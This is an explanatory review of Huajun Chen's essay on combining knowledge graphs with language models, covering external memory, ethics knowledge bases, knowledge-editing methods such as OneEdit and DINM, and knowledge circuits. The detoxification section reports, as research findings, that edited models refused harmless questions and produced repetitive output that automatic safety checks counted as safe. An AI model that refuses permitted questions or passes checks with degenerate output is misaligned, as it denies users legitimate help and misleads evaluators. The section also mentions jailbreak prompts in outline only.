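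Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each. One used 5.7 billion of its weights for the table, while the other used that many for additional ordinary computation. The table raised the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9, but on PopQA only from 19.2 to 19.4. The researchers attribute these results to the table doing routine work that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. This gives some support to Chen's view that separation makes better use of a model's size.

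With Engram's table switched off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension, so the table holds much of what the model needs for factual recall. This is a harsh test, though, because the model had never learned to work without the table. Nobody can correct Dublin's entry by reading the table, since it holds vectors and different phrases can share an address. Engram therefore does little to meet the authentic-knowledge criterion.

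*KBLaM* (2024) comes closer to Chen's proposal because it starts from readable triples. An encoder turns each triple into a pair of vectors that the language model can use at every attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another. Operators can update the triples without retraining the model, but it has to process every triple for every question. With *AtlasKV* (2025), this work grows only with the cube root of the number of triples, so a graph a thousand times larger adds only about ten times as much work.

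*Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains a separate memory network on large amounts of text. This fits Chen's description of a "separate, likely very *large* knowledge model" more literally than a database does, but its knowledge is still stored in weights. In *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) note that text memories are easy to inspect and revise but slow a model down as they grow. They describe a shift in the field towards memories stored in parameters, which are faster to reuse. If that shift continues, memory and reasoning may become more separate without people being able to verify more of what models know.

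### Reorganising knowledge inside the model

Chen's second route would keep knowledge in the model but change how the model stores it. Chen argues that people think by association, while facts that ought to be connected show no such pattern in a model's weights. Chen calls this a "cognitive gap" and proposes to close it with more structured training material and new training objectives, which could turn a language model into a large knowledge model.

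The evidence for the gap is weak. The essay cites *StructGPT* (2023), by Jinhao Jiang and colleagues, whose subtitle describes a framework for reasoning over structured data. That concerns how a model uses external data, so it doesn't obviously support a claim about how weights store facts. The citation may be a mistake. The next paragraph has two citation errors: a reference to "restructure pretraining" leads to an unrelated paper on graphs, and the entry for structure-inducing pretraining has another paper's title. Research on knowledge circuits, the connected components that produce a given fact, addresses the question more directly.

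Even if the gap exists, making a model's storage more like a knowledge graph might not make it more human. The "knowledge soup" the essay borrows from Sowa is loosely organised, while a graph is fixed and explicit. Human memory is also fallible, so resembling it more closely would not by itself make a model more accurate.

The two routes also conflict in practice. Zhao and colleagues excluded "Ajaccio" from the training loss to move Napoleon's birthplace out of the weights. Under the second route, the model would learn "Ajaccio" along with its links to Corsica and the Bonaparte family. Moving more knowledge outside the model leaves less inside to reorganise. The five criteria contain the same conflict, because augmented pretraining requires humanlike storage inside the model and authentic knowledge requires a separate store.

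Dividing knowledge between the model and a database could reduce the conflict. The model might keep general concepts, organised more carefully, while the database holds names and dates. Zhao and colleagues divide knowledge in roughly this way, but Chen does not say which knowledge belongs where. In the short term, Bengio and Hu would encourage language models to organise their knowledge into reusable parts, and in the long term they would separate it.

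### Human values as a knowledge base

For the fifth criterion, Chen proposes "sophisticated ethics knowledge bases" as targets for training. The essay's main precedent is KnowPAT, a method that Chen co-developed for answering questions in specialist fields. KnowPAT works in three steps:

1. It retrieves facts related to a question from a specialist knowledge graph.
2. It uses triples of differing quality to build a set of better and worse answers.
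3. It trains the model to prefer the better ones.

The essay says that this improves performance and alignment with human preferences but gives no figures. Success at specialist questions would show that a model can learn from a graph to prefer relevant facts, but not that it can learn ethics that way.

Chen connects this to "weak-to-strong generalization", a 2023 OpenAI study of how weak supervisors might guide stronger models. In the essay's version, a small but accurate knowledge graph would supervise a model with broader but less reliable knowledge. OpenAI's weak supervisor was a smaller model that could label any example but made mistakes, whereas a graph has fewer mistakes but can only be used to check answers about what it contains. Correcting a model about Dublin may not improve its answers about towns that the graph omits, and the essay cites no test of whether it would.

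Values raise a further problem because people disagree about them. A knowledge base can record that Dutch law permits euthanasia under certain conditions and that the Catholic Church opposes it, and an editor can check both facts. But KnowPAT's second step requires judging which answer is better, and people dispute that when the question is about values. Whoever ranked the answers would be choosing a side, and that choice might look like a fact in the finished database.

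It is hard to write down a principle completely, even when people agree on it. Most people accept that lying is wrong, yet many would lie to protect someone from a murderer. Bengio and colleagues write that it appears impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Their Scientist AI would instead consider several plausible readings of a safety rule and could block an action that was dangerous under only some of them.

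OpenAI has also moved towards judgment. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and care. It dropped much of the detailed style guidance, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI kept some firm boundaries, and an ethics knowledge base could plausibly hold such rules. It would be less useful for the cases OpenAI now leaves to the model's judgment, because nobody has written those down in advance.

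## How the essay relates to the group's work on editing and locating knowledge

The essay gives a rationale for knowledge editing, which Chen's group was already working on when it appeared. Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact or behaviour in a trained model while leaving the rest unchanged. In May 2023, seven months before the essay, the group released *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), a comparison of existing methods with Yunzhi Yao as lead author. In August it released EasyEdit, a toolkit for running such methods, with Peng Wang as lead author. Chen co-authored both, but Ningyu Zhang, a colleague at Zhejiang University, and several students have led much of this research.

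### What the essay says about editing

In the revised essay, Chen gives editing three purposes: correcting errors, removing harmful content and updating old facts. An editor has to find the fact in the model and then decide how far the change should reach. The second task is hard because a model's knowledge is interconnected. If Ireland moved its capital from Dublin to Cork, a model should change its answer to "Which river flows through the Irish capital?" but not to "Where was James Joyce born?" An edit could easily fail to change the first answer or wrongly change the second. Chen adds that edits to a model, unlike edits to a graph, don't always reverse cleanly.

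The essay suggests three ways knowledge graphs could help with editing. Verified triples could serve as a reference for the corrected fact. The links around a fact could show what else has to change. Developers could also use a graph from pretraining onwards to guide how the model organises its knowledge, so that later edits have clear limits.

Chen calls guidance from pretraining onwards the most effective option, though a challenging one. It also has the weakest support, because the essay cites *Editing Large Language Models* for it, and that paper compares ways of changing already trained models. The idea is also in tension with Chen's other proposal, to move knowledge out of the model altogether.

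### OneEdit

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *OneEdit*, came closest to putting these ideas into practice. Their system edits a graph and a language model together, and it has three parts:

1. The interpreter, a small language model, decides whether a user is asking a question or changing a fact, and turns each change into a triple.
2. The controller compares the triple with the graph, resolves conflicts and adds related triples.
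3. The editor, built on EasyEdit, applies the changes to the language model and stores each one so that it can undo it later.

One of the paper's examples is Ivana Trump, who divorced Donald Trump and later married Riccardo Mazzucchelli. If an ordinary editor changes only her husband, the model may still output her name when someone asks for Donald Trump's wife. OneEdit's graph holds the old marriage in both directions, as (Donald Trump, wife, Ivana Trump) and (Ivana Trump, husband, Donald Trump). When a user enters her new husband, the controller finds the conflict. The system then removes the old marriage and writes the new one into the graph and the model, again in both directions.

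For methods that alter the weights, the editor stores each edit as a set of differences. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and Δᵢ for the change made by edit i, the edited model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ,

and undoing edit k means subtracting Δₖ. This is a direct answer to Chen's concern about reversing edits. Zhang and colleagues describe the removal as perfect, but the editor calculated any later edits with Δₖ still in place, so those edits might carry some trace of it.

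The graph has less authority here than in the essay. The newest edit always takes precedence, and the controller changes the graph to match it. The graph therefore serves as a map and a record of edits, but not as a verified reference. The published procedure also treats any second value as a conflict. Followed literally, it would delete the record of a person's first child when a user entered the second.

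Zhang and colleagues judged the system by three measures:

- **Reliability** is the share of edited facts for which the model's most probable answer is the new one.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated questions to which the model's answer stays the same.
- **Portability** is accuracy on related questions that the edit should affect. These include the reversed fact, the same question with a different name for the subject, and "one-hop" questions, which need a further step. After an edit changes the US president from Trump to Biden, for instance, the model should also name a different First Lady.

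The researchers built two test collections, one on American politicians and one on academics, from about 500 entities in Wikidata. The edits were deliberately false, so that the model could not already know them. These are the results for the politicians with GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights:

| Method | Reliability | Locality | Reversed fact | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.235 | 0.176 |
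| MEMIT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.581 | 0.402 |
| GRACE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OneEdit with GRACE | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.713 |

ROME and MEMIT change the weights that seem to matter most for a fact. GRACE leaves the weights alone and stores corrections separately, using them only when a matching question comes up, which explains why its corrections don't disturb other answers or carry over to other questions. These component scores are safer to use than the paper's averages, some of which don't match them. The averages for ROME and MEMIT on a second model, Qwen2-7B, are identical to those for GPT-J-6B, although the component scores differ.

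OneEdit's large gain on one-hop questions partly measures how much the graph covers. For each edit, the controller passed eight related triples to the editor, which wrote them into the model too, so the answer to a one-hop question could be something OneEdit had just written in. The researchers also built the test questions from the graph, so its coverage was bound to be good. The result shows that a graph can supply the consequences of an edit, but it doesn't show that the edited model can work them out.

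The results for repeated edits are more persuasive. When three users in turn changed the same fact in GPT-J-6B, locality fell to 0.006 with ROME and 0.328 with MEMIT alone. OneEdit with MEMIT kept locality at 0.983, presumably because it removed each old edit before adding the next, but its reliability was 0.832, lower than the 0.987 for MEMIT alone.

Zhang and colleagues call OneEdit a prototype. They tested it only on small models and graphs. It recognises a limited range of instructions, and its protection against malicious edits is rudimentary. It also performs worse when the interpreter extracts the wrong triple or the graph lacks the relevant facts.

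### Editing out unsafe answers

The group has also applied editing to the removal of harmful content, without using a graph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, introduced a method called DINM that needs only one example: a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, with a safe reply and an unsafe one. DINM finds the layer ℓ where the model's internal vectors h for the two replies differ most,

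ℓ = argmax ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖,

and adjusts weights in that layer to make the safe reply more likely. A second term in the training loss discourages changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

On attacks that differed from the example, the average share of safe replies rose from 43.5% to 86.7% for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% for Mistral-7B. Editing also lowered Mistral's score on trivia questions from 51.2 to 47.5 and its score on summaries from 16.4 to 13.0. Edited models refused some harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, and tended to repeat themselves.

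The repetition may be a bigger problem than it first appeared. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, point out that an automatic safety check will pass a reply such as "Car. Car. Car." They applied DINM to six models, with 50 test prompts. Unsafe replies almost disappeared, but most of the models fell into severe repetition, and Mistral-7B produced little else. Only Qwen2-7B avoided it. Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe replies. Some of the success Wang and colleagues reported for Mistral may therefore come from a model that could no longer write properly.

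Dong and colleagues also applied ten edits to each model, one after another, as a developer might to deal with many kinds of attack. Only Llama2-7B improved steadily. For most models, edits made in English did little to stop the same attacks in other languages.

### Where a model keeps a fact

Chen asks how models store and activate knowledge but leaves the question open. Earlier research had located facts mainly in the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the vector for each word separately. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT rely on the idea that if a fact has a location, it can be changed there.

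Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, argue that facts depend on the connections between components as well. These components include attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The researchers switched off one connection e at a time and measured how much less likely the right answer became:

S(e) = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, with e switched off).

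If S(e) was below a set threshold, they removed the connection for good. They call what remains a knowledge circuit.

Their main experiment covered 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium, an older and fairly small model. They built a circuit for each kind from one set of questions, then tested it on those questions and on new ones. An answer counted as correct if it was among the ten most probable next words. The circuits used less than 10% of the network. On the questions used to build them, the circuits averaged 73%, against 98% for the full model. On new questions they scored 47%, against 44% for the full model and zero for random circuits of the same size.

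Results varied widely around the averages. For the official languages of countries, the circuit scored 75% on new questions and the full model only 16%, possibly because other components interfere. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the score fell from 93% to 13%. On capital cities, neither the circuit nor the full model got any of the new questions right, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model recalls a capital such as Dublin.

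In the circuit for "The official language of France is", one attention head picks up the word "language" and another carries information from "France" to the end of the sentence. An MLP three layers later combines the two, and "French" becomes the most probable next word. These two pieces of information resemble the relation and subject of a triple, which is some evidence against Chen's claim that storage in models has no graph-like pattern. But Chen's complaint is that models don't connect related facts to each other, and the circuits don't resolve this because they only show how a model retrieves one kind of fact.

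Yao and colleagues also examined what editing does to a circuit. The editing method ROME added the new answer at the subject of the sentence, and an existing attention head carried it forward. A second method, based on fine-tuning, wrote the answer into one component, which then dominated the rest. After either method made "Intel" the answer to one question, the edited model also named Intel as the creator of Windows Server. When the researchers changed the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, the model gave "China" as the official currency of his home country. The researchers suggest that edits may add a strong signal to a circuit without changing what the model has stored.

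*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey from the group, considers this question more broadly. It covers how a model's knowledge changes over time and how the model uses that knowledge at three levels: memorisation, comprehension and application, and creation.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed circuits as they formed. They continued the training of several small models on invented biographies and examined the circuits along the way. The models learned new facts about people they already knew something about more easily than facts about complete strangers. To measure how far a circuit relied on a few connections, the researchers calculated its entropy,

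H = −Σ P(e) log P(e),

where P(e) is connection e's share of the total importance. A lower H means that fewer connections do most of the work. H fell quickly at first and then more slowly, which Ou and colleagues interpret as a phase of forming the circuit followed by one of refining it. In GPT-2 Small the turning point came at the seventh pass through the data, and in the larger TinyLlama at the first.

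This research comes closest to Chen's idea of guiding how a model stores knowledge during training. Ou and colleagues suggest arranging training material so that models can absorb new information more efficiently, but leave that for others to test. Their models learned from ordinary sentences, so the study doesn't show whether training on a graph would make later edits easier.

### How far an edit carries over

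Weak portability is an old problem, which the group reported in *Editing Large Language Models*. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports little improvement in the standard methods. (Qizhou Chen of East China Normal University led this study, not Huajun Chen.) The researchers used ROME to edit Qwen3-8B and tested it on MQuAKE, a collection of questions that require several facts. The edited model gave the new answer to 98.4% of direct questions, but it scored only 23.9% on questions that needed further steps, slightly below its 25.0% before editing.

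Chen and colleagues also trained an editor on examples of how changes should spread. It scored 47.9% on the same questions, and 88.8% after more training on a sample of MQuAKE. Much of the higher score seems to come from familiarity with the type of question.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test is part of the problem. The test gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the job of a certain person's father, and requires the answer immediately. This criticism applies to the group's own work, because *Editing Large Language Models* defined portability and EasyEdit measures it with this kind of test.

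Ye and colleagues asked edited models similar questions in ordinary chat messages, which allowed the models to reason. Qwen3.5-9B edited with ROME scored 65.8 out of 100 for factual accuracy, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. The edited model tended to succeed or fail completely, with full marks on 57% of questions and none on 24%. In about four fifths of its correct answers, it worked through the steps in order.

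If this result holds more widely, OneEdit's main advantage will matter less, because a model that can work out the consequences of an edit doesn't need a graph to supply them. But better reasoning doesn't remove the side effects. In sentence-completion tests of other facts about the same subject, the same edited model rated the new answer above the correct one in 67% of cases. For example, an edit making Dublin the capital of Scotland might lead a model to prefer "Scotland" when completing "The river that flows through Dublin is the".

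The group has since developed CaKE, a method that relies more on the model's own reasoning. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as guiding a model to activate the changed fact and form new reasoning pathways. CaKE tries to get the model to derive the consequences of an edit, which is closer to what Ye and colleagues recommend than OneEdit's approach of taking them from a graph.
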